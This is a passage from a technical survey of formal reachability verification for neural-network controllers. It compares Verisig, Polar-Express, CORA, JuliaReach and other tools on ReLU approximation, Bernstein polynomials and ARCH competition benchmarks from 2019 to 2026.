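If all 20 neurons in a layer have uncertain signs, there are up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sign combinations. Reaching that maximum requires at least 20 inputs that can vary independently. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer changes sign along a straight line, and 20 lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions. The cruise control network has five inputs, two of them constant, so its first layer of 20 neurons could produce at most 1,351 sign combinations if it used ReLU.

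Later layers can split each of these regions again, and the branching repeats at every command. If each command left the sign of just one neuron uncertain, there would be 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, possible paths through the racing car's 70 commands. The quadrotor, with its eight separate commands, has the same problem. Flow* also over-approximates the overlap between a set and a guard, so it may follow combinations of signs that no real state produces.

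Splitting the starting set would help, because a smaller set leaves the signs of fewer ReLU inputs uncertain. But Flow* follows each remaining path separately, whereas an integer programming solver can discard many combinations of signs at once.

### The missing derivative

The Taylor-model versions with a series of order k need the activation function to have k + 1 derivatives throughout the neuron's input range. ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

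This matters only for neurons whose input range contains zero. If the range is entirely positive, the output equals the input, so the Taylor model passes through unchanged. If it is entirely negative, the output is zero. A ReLU neuron adds no approximation error in either case, whereas a sigmoid neuron always adds some.

### Replacing ReLU with a smooth function

Ivanov and colleagues proposed two ways around the problem. One, suggested in the published version of their first paper, was to approximate networks that have other activation functions with sigmoid networks, using an analytic bound on the error. They expected this to make arbitrary networks verifiable.

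Replacing ReLU neurons with sigmoid neurons is difficult because it takes so many of them. One simple construction approximates ReLU with a staircase of steep sigmoids. To stay within about 0.01 of ReLU on inputs up to 1, the staircase needs 50 steps of height 0.02, so a layer of 20 ReLU neurons would become a layer of 1,000 sigmoid neurons. These neurons would also have large weights, which enlarge the remainder.

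In the 2020 journal article, Ivanov and colleagues suggested replacing each ReLU with a smooth function such as Swish and then applying the Taylor-model method. Softplus shows how well this can work, because a parameter β controls how sharply it bends:

s(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz))/β.

Softplus, s(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, differs from ReLU most at zero, by ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. For Swish, z·σ(βz), the largest difference is about 0.28/β. A proof about the smooth network does not automatically hold for the ReLU network, so Verisig would have to add the largest difference for the chosen function to the remainder of every neuron.

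A large β makes the difference small but the derivatives large. The first derivative of s is σ(βz), and each further derivative gains a factor of β, so the third can reach 0.096β². If a neuron's input lies between −r and r, the error bound of a second-order series is therefore up to 0.016β²r³. Swish's derivatives grow with the same powers of β.

The table shows both errors for softplus on inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, where ReLU rises only from 0 to 0.1.

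| β | Difference from ReLU | Error bound of the series | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0693 | 0.0015 | 0.0708 |
| 30 | 0.0231 | 0.0144 | 0.0375 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 0.1604 | 0.1673 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 16.04 | 16.04 |

No choice of β brings the total error much below 0.037. A higher order helps only a little, because the series around zero converges only for inputs less than π/β from zero, and raising β to sharpen the bend shrinks that range. To cover inputs up to 0.1, β must stay below 31.4, and at that value softplus already differs from ReLU by 0.022.

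A polynomial fitted directly to ReLU encloses it more tightly. On the same interval, z/2 + 5z² is never above ReLU and at most 0.0125 below it, so the polynomial plus the remainder [0, 0.0125] encloses ReLU. The width of this remainder is a third of the best total for softplus. A proof only requires the polynomial and its remainder to contain the function, so it doesn't matter that ReLU has no Taylor series at zero. Polar uses fitted polynomials for ReLU neurons.

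ReLU is harder to approximate than a smooth function, even with a fitted polynomial. Halving the input range halves the polynomial's error on ReLU, but it reduces the error bound of a second-order series for the sigmoid by a factor of at least eight. Splitting the starting set therefore improves accuracy less for each ReLU neuron whose sign remains uncertain.

Ivanov and colleagues did not carry out either proposal in *Verisig 2.0*.

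### The 2019 and 2021 competitions

The restriction had practical consequences in the friendly competition at ARCH, an annual workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. The competition has had a category for systems with neural network controllers since 2019. The organisers do not rank the tools, and each team uses its own computers.

In the category's first year, three tools tried five benchmarks, according to *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019). All the controllers supplied had ReLU neurons and linear outputs. Verisig could not analyse any of them, so its team trained tanh networks for two of the benchmarks. In 2021, Verisig applied to only two of the seven benchmarks, according to *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021).

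The table lists the benchmarks. Tora is a cart on a spring that a rotating weight inside it must bring to rest.

| Year | Benchmark | Controllers supplied | Verisig's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cruise control | ReLU, 3 to 10 layers of 20 | safe for 5 seconds, with a 3 × 20 tanh network |
| 2019 | Cart and pole | ReLU, layers of 24, 48 and 12 | safe for 0.5 seconds, with a tanh network of 48 and 24 neurons |
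| 2019 | Three-variable system | ReLU, layers of 300 and 200 | none |
| 2019 | Tora | ReLU, 3 × 100 | none |
| 2019 | Unicycle | ReLU, 1 × 500 | none |
| 2021 | Cruise control | ReLU, 5 × 20 | safe for 5 seconds, with a tanh network |
| 2021 | Tora | ReLU, 3 × 100; ReLU with tanh; sigmoid | reachable sets for the sigmoid network |
| 2021 | Unicycle | 1 × 500 | none |
| 2021 | Aircraft collision avoidance | nine ReLU networks, 5 × 20 | none |
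| 2021 | Single pendulum, double pendulum, airplane | not specified | none |

The two cruise control proofs covered only small parts of the starting set. In 2019, Verisig used a front-car position range of 1 metre instead of 20, a rear-car position range of half a metre instead of one, and speed ranges a quarter as wide as the benchmark's, which together make up 1/640 of the full set. The team wrote that the rest could be verified piece by piece in the same way, but gave no running time. In the journal article, integration-based Verisig took nine hours per piece on slightly larger pieces. At that rate, the 640 pieces would take 240 days on one core.

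The cart-and-pole benchmark shows that branching can make verification slow even without ReLU. The controller pushes the cart left or right with full force, depending on which of its two outputs is larger, and the pole has to stay within 15 degrees of upright. The starting set covered the full range of angles and angular velocities, but only a tenth of the range for the cart's position and a tenth for its velocity. Verisig split this set into 100 pieces, which took an average of 947 seconds each, or 26 hours in total. Because the number of paths grew exponentially, it could prove safety for only half a second of a four-second run. Covering the whole starting set for that half second would take about 110 days on one core. Neither of the other tools had any result on this benchmark.

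The tool Sherlock succeeded on the other three 2019 benchmarks, for which Verisig had no entry. Sherlock approximates a ReLU network by a polynomial, bounds the error with integer programming, and passes the result to Flow*. It took 41 seconds for the three-variable system, 19 seconds for Tora and 329 seconds for the unicycle. Flow* could therefore handle these plants, but Verisig lacked a way to represent their ReLU controllers.

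In 2021, Verisig's cruise control proof covered 1/320 of the full starting set. For Tora, Johnson and colleagues report that Verisig's sets for the sigmoid controller stayed tight, which they credit to preconditioning and shrink wrapping. NNV's result on the same controller was "unknown".

The 2021 competition report has no running times for Verisig, but Ivanov and colleagues used the same piece of the starting set and the same model of processor in *Verisig 2.0*. Their proof took 1,512 seconds on one core. At that rate, all 320 pieces would take about three and a half hours on 40 cores. JuliaReach proved the ReLU version safe in half a second on a laptop processor, but the two controllers are different networks, so the times are not directly comparable. JuliaReach encloses the network's outputs in zonotopes, sets formed by adding line segments to a centre point, and converts them to Taylor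 models for the plant. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021), which describes this method, reports the first successful analysis of all the competition's benchmark problems.

The choice of benchmarks affects this record. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues proposed such benchmarks earlier in *Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, and say they used ReLU in every hidden layer because the available verification methods handled it better. By contrast, the *Verisig 2.0* comparison, in which NNV proved nothing, used only sigmoid and tanh controllers.

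Training a new tanh controller, as Verisig's team did, is reasonable while the design can still change, but the proof then covers only the new controller, which may behave differently from the original. In 2021, the team changed the starting conditions for cruise control because their tanh network performed slightly differently from the original. Retraining would not help with the aircraft benchmark, since the aim is to check the nine networks that issue the climb and descent advice.

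## 2022 to 2026: newer tools on the same problems

Polar, a tool from 2022, keeps Verisig's layer-by-layer Taylor models but also accepts ReLU networks. *POLAR* (2022) argues that the earlier method is limited because Taylor series need derivatives and because the remainders can grow so fast from layer to layer that the result is little better than interval arithmetic. Polar addresses the first problem with Bernstein polynomials and the second with symbolic remainders. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster version and compares its running time with that of Verisig 2.0.

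### Bernstein polynomials

A Bernstein polynomial uses only the values of a function, not its derivatives. For a function f on [a, b], let s = (x − a)/(b − a), which runs from 0 to 1. The polynomial of order k is

B(x) = Σ f(a + i(b − a)/k)·C(k, i)·sⁱ(1 − s)ᵏ⁻ⁱ,

with the sum over i from 0 to k. For ReLU on [−0.1, 0.1] and k = 2, the three values are 0, 0 and 0.1, so B(x) = 0.1s² = 2.5(x + 0.1)².

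Bernstein polynomials work much better than Taylor series on wide intervals. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], the third-order Bernstein polynomial is off by at most 0.107 and the ninth-order one by 0.054, compared with 0.815 and 3.463 for Taylor series of the same orders around 0.

On narrow intervals, Taylor polynomials can be more accurate than Bernstein polynomials of the same order, although *POLAR* states that Bernstein polynomials are always more accurate. On [−0.2, 0.2], the third-order Taylor polynomial of the sigmoid is off by 0.0000007 and the Bernstein polynomial by 0.00005. Polar-Express computes both kinds and keeps whichever gives the neuron's output the smaller remainder.

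A more accurate polynomial doesn't always give a smaller remainder, because the polynomial also multiplies the error in the neuron's input. For an input error of ±0.1, Wang and colleagues compare the sigmoid's Taylor polynomial, whose linear coefficient is 0.25, with a slightly less accurate one whose coefficient is 0.24855. They report remainders of about ±0.047 and ±0.025, respectively. The first figure is probably a slip, since 0.25 × 0.1 is 0.025 and everything else adds less than 0.001. If so, the less accurate polynomial still gives a smaller remainder, but only by about 2 per cent.

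To bound the error of a Bernstein polynomial on [a, b], Polar compares it with the function at m evenly spaced points and adds an allowance for the gaps between them. If the function's slope never exceeds L, neither does the polynomial's, so their difference changes at a rate of at most 2L. No input is more than half a spacing from a sample, so an allowance of L(b − a)/m is enough. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4] with 100 samples, the allowance is 0.02.

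For ReLU, Polar-Express computes the remainder without sampling. The Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never falls below the function, and for ReLU the gap is largest at zero, where it equals B(0). In the example above, B(0) is 0.025, so the tool lowers the polynomial by half that amount and uses a remainder of ±0.0125. This is twice as wide as the remainder [0, 0.0125] for the polynomial z/2 + 5z² on the same interval, but computing it takes only one evaluation of the Bernstein polynomial. On the B5 plant with a ReLU controller, this change cut the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds and made the reachable sets tighter.

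### Remainders kept as matrices

If a square rotates by 45 degrees at each of ten steps and a tool encloses it in an axis-aligned box after every step, the area doubles each time. Multiplying the ten rotations together first avoids this growth. The combined rotation is 450 degrees, or one and a quarter turns, which maps the square onto itself, so the final box is the same size as the original square.

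Polar applies the same idea to the remainders inside a network. If W₁ is a layer's weight matrix and Q₁ contains the linear coefficients of its activation polynomials, an incoming remainder I leaves the layer as Q₁W₁I, plus some smaller terms. After another layer, the main term becomes Q₂W₂Q₁W₁I. Polar stores the product of the matrices and computes an interval only when it needs one.

This lets errors cancel. Suppose two neurons receive the same input with an error of ±0.1, and each passes on a quarter of it. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other, interval arithmetic gives an error of ±0.05, while the matrix product gives zero. Verisig 2.0 also limits the wrapping effect, using rotations, but it puts a new box around the remainder in every layer.

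Polar still uses intervals to bound the terms that come from the curvature of the activation function. The extra matrices also make the running time grow with the square of the number of layers, whereas Verisig's grows linearly.

*POLAR* demonstrates its method on a sigmoid network with two hidden layers of two neurons. Ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic gave remainders of around 10²³ in the first layer, while Bernstein polynomials gave ±0.132 at the output. Verisig's error bound in the first layer would be much smaller than 10²³. No weight in the example is larger than 3, so no first-layer neuron's input is more than 10 from the middle of its range, and Verisig's bound for a second-order series is then at most 10³/48, or about 21. An error of 21 is still useless for a sigmoid, whose output stays between 0 and 1, so the example still shows a weakness of Taylor series.

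### Polar-Express against Verisig 2.0

Wang and colleagues ran Verisig 2.0, Polar-Express and five other tools on a computer with a six-core processor. They adjusted each tool's settings for each problem so that the tools computed similar sets, then compared their running times. Verisig 2.0 could attempt only the 18 cases with sigmoid or tanh neurons. It settled 14 of them, and Polar-Express settled all 18.

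Twelve of these cases use the six small plants B1 to B5 and Tora. Among these, Polar-Express settled each case that Verisig 2.0 settled, and was 8 to 47 times as fast. The speed gap was wider on most of the larger problems. Times in the table are in seconds.

| Problem | Network | Verisig 2.0 | Polar-Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | sigmoid, 2 × 16 | 70 | 3.1 |
| Quadrotor, eight commands | tanh, 2 × 20 | 961 | 13 |
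| Cruise control | tanh, 3 × 20 | 1,980 | 2.8 |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | unknown after 1,272 | 8.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | tanh, 2 × 64 | unknown after 3,331 | 46 |
| Quadrotor, 12 variables | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | unknown after 17,940 | 529 |

On the last problem, Verisig 2.0 worked for five hours without getting past the first control step.

The paper doesn't explain the factor of 700 on cruise control, but the rotated coordinates are a likely cause, as with the wide Mountain Car network. With 20 neurons per layer, a second-order polynomial in Verisig 2.0 can have 231 terms. In Polar it can have at most 28, because Polar uses only the six variables of the two cars.

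Some of these results change how to read the 2021 table. No tool there could settle the tanh controller on B2, but Polar-Express proved in under two seconds that this controller reaches its goal. On B5, Polar-Express and Verisig 2.0 both found that the sigmoid controller misses its goal. This agrees with the plot caption in *Verisig 2.0* and contradicts reading the paper's table entry as a proof that the controller reaches its goal. On B4, all the tools that reached a verdict, including Verisig 2.0, found that both the sigmoid and the tanh controller miss the goal, although the 2021 table gives times for both. If the two papers used the same controllers and goals, the 2021 table must give a time whenever a tool reached a verdict, whether the controller reached its goal or missed it.

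Wang and colleagues also tested the simple approach that Verisig was designed to avoid, using the network verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the commands and passing that range to Flow*. The combination verified none of the cases, settling only the two B4 cases, both negatively, and returning "unknown" on the rest. Tight bounds on the network were not enough because the tool lost the link between states and commands.

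### Zonotopes and linear bounds

Other tools keep part of that link with simpler shapes than Taylor models. Manganaris and colleagues describe CORA and JuliaReach as long-maintained packages for general reachability analysis that later added support for neural networks.

The zonotopes that JuliaReach uses for the network have flat sides, because each point is a centre plus fixed vectors multiplied by factors between −1 and 1. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can be curved because they also allow products and powers of these factors. For example, a polynomial zonotope can exactly represent the piece of a parabola formed by the points (a, a²) for a between −1 and 1, while an ordinary zonotope can only enclose it.

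CROWN-Reach is the closest to Verisig because it still runs Flow* for the plant. For the network, it computes two linear functions of the input that bound the output from below and above. For an input z between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. CROWN-Reach combines these bounds symbolically with the Taylor models from Flow*, which preserves how the commands depend on the states. Linear bounds are cruder than polynomials, but a graphics processor can compute them quickly, so the tool can split the starting set into many pieces.

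Several of these tools also look for violations. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA encloses that run in a reachable set to prove that the controller fails. With Verisig, somebody has to find the violating run separately.

### The competitions from 2022 to 2026

Verisig took part in the ARCH competition in 2019 and 2021 and has been absent since 2022. Polar's developers co-wrote the report on the 2022 competition, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022). Only members of the teams behind CORA, JuliaReach and NNV wrote the next year's report, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023).

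*ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) lists five participating tools. CROWN-Reach and GoTube were new that year. GoTube gives a statistical guarantee, which holds with a confidence that the user chooses. In 2025, immrax replaced GoTube. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach as the remaining tools and Verisig as a past participant.

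The comparison has also become fairer because all tools have run on the same server since 2023, though each team still chooses its own tool's settings.

Immrax models the network as adjusting its command continuously, instead of holding it between samples as the other tools do. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the single-pendulum controller meets its requirement, but Immrax showed that the same controller fails when its feedback is continuous.

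The benchmarks in 2026 were the same 12 as in 2025, with networks of at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Some remain hard, including one in which the network balances a pole on a cart by issuing 50 commands a second for ten seconds. Only CORA had a proof for it, which covered 40 per cent of the starting range in each of four variables, or 2.6 per cent of the starting set. No tool that reported a result could solve a docking problem with a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target.

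On the competition's 12-variable quadrotor, CORA took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, took almost an hour. JuliaReach completed a proof only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six directions.

### One problem, five years of tools

Both older and newer tools have been tested on Tora, the cart on a spring. In the competition's version for a 3 × 20 sigmoid controller, the cart starts with a position between −0.77 and −0.75 and a velocity between −0.45 and −0.43. Within five seconds, it must reach a position between −0.1 and 0.2 and a velocity between −0.9 and −0.6. Wang and colleagues used the same goal and time limit. The Tora case in *Verisig 2.0* has a network of the same size and appears to be the same problem.

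The table gives times in seconds for the sigmoid controller. Each column is a different test, and only the last two were run on the same machine. The 2025 figures come from Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

| Tool | 2021, 40-core test | 2023, six-core test | 2025, competition server | 2026, competition server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig 2.0 | 50 | 24 | – | – |
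| Polar-Express | – | 0.5 | – | – |
| CORA | – | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| CROWN-Reach | – | – | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| JuliaReach | – | 19.5 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| NNV | unknown | unknown | 118 | – |

For the tanh controller, Verisig 2.0 took 43 seconds in 2021. The competition also has a Tora case labelled "tanh", but most teams describe its network as ReLU layers with a tanh output, so its times are not comparable with that result. Immrax solved the sigmoid case in 0.02 seconds in 2025 and 0.04 seconds in 2026, but with continuous feedback.

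The server has a 64-core AMD processor, and nobody has run Verisig 2.0 on it for the competition. But hardware alone is unlikely to explain the difference. When all three tools ran on the same computer in 2023, Polar-Express was 47 times as fast as Verisig 2.0, and CORA was nine times as fast.

JuliaReach's reported time dropped from 19.5 seconds to 0.46 mostly because the two figures come from different runs. By default, the tool runs each computation twice and reports the time of the second run, after the program has warmed up. Wang and colleagues reported the time of the first run and found that memory allocation took up most of it.

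### Who runs the comparisons

The developers of the winning tool ran most of the direct comparisons. Ivanov and colleagues ran the tests in which Verisig 2.0 beat ReachNN* and NNV, and two years later Polar's developers ran those in which Polar beat Verisig 2.0. This can favor the developers' own tool, because they know its settings best and choose the problems.

NNV shows how much this can matter. It returned "unknown" on the sigmoid Tora controller in both of those tests. In 2025, its developers proved the same case by splitting the starting set into 384 pieces. NNV had changed in the meantime, but splitting was already possible in 2021. An "unknown" in a rival's table may therefore mean only that a single run on the whole starting set was too imprecise.

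Verisig 2.0 might also do better if its developers ran it. On Tora, however, it was faster in the 2023 test than in its own paper, despite running on far fewer cores, which suggests that Wang and colleagues chose its settings with some care. On cruise control it took 1,980 seconds, compared with 1,512 on one core in 2021. Even the 529 seconds that Ivanov and colleagues measured on 40 cores is almost 200 times what Polar-Express needed on six. Better settings could plausibly change some of the "unknown" results, but they are unlikely to eliminate such a large difference in speed.

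The competition that runs the tools on the same server could settle this question, but Verisig stopped competing before it began, and neither version of Polar was entered from 2024 to 2026.

Researchers still cite Verisig. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites the original paper, the racing car study and Verisig 2.0, alongside Polar. Other recent papers cite related tools. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) cites Polar and Flow*, and *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) cites ReachNN, NNV and the report on the 2021 competition, the last to include Verisig. These citations show which tools researchers know, but not that anyone has timed Verisig again.

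### Gradient descent in the loop

Verisig's first author has also applied Taylor models and shrink wrapping to controllers that need no neural network. In the 2026 work by Le and colleagues, the controller plans several commands ahead, looks for a plan with a low predicted cost, and carries out only the first command. The cost penalises distance from the target and large commands. Finding the best plan exactly can take too long on a moving vehicle, so the controller improves its plan with a fixed number of gradient descent steps and uses the result.

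A small example shows why the steps matter for a proof. Suppose a command u changes the state x to x + u, and the cost is (x + u)² + u². The best command is −0.5x. The slope of the cost with respect to u is 2x + 4u, and each step of gradient descent subtracts a fraction of that slope from u, here a tenth. Starting from u = 0, the first step gives −0.2x and the second gives −0.32x. A controller that stops after two steps applies −0.32x, so a proof that assumed −0.5x would describe a different system.

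Le and colleagues therefore treat each gradient step as a jump in a larger system whose variables include the planned commands. The plant's state stays fixed during these steps, as it does in Verisig while the signal passes through the network's layers. Each step acts like a layer, except that its formula comes from the cost function and the plant's equations instead of trained weights.

These formulas can be very long. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the controller plans four steps ahead with two commands each, and the slope for the first command is a sum of 75 nonlinear terms. For a cart balancing a pole, with a plan of six steps, the slope is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. The controllers act ten times a second and run five gradient steps per command for the quadrotor and eight for the cart. Over five seconds, the tool has to follow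 250 gradient steps for the quadrotor and 400 for the cart.

The tool applies shrink wrapping to the plant's variables between commands. Inside the gradient descent, it uses the variant that gives each remainder its own variable, so errors can cancel from one step to the next, much as Polar's matrices let them cancel in a network.

The method still needs a suitable controller. Le and colleagues tuned the cost function by hand for the quadrotor and used a systematic search to tune it for the cart. They also made the gradient steps shrink as the descent proceeds, to make the controller easier to verify.
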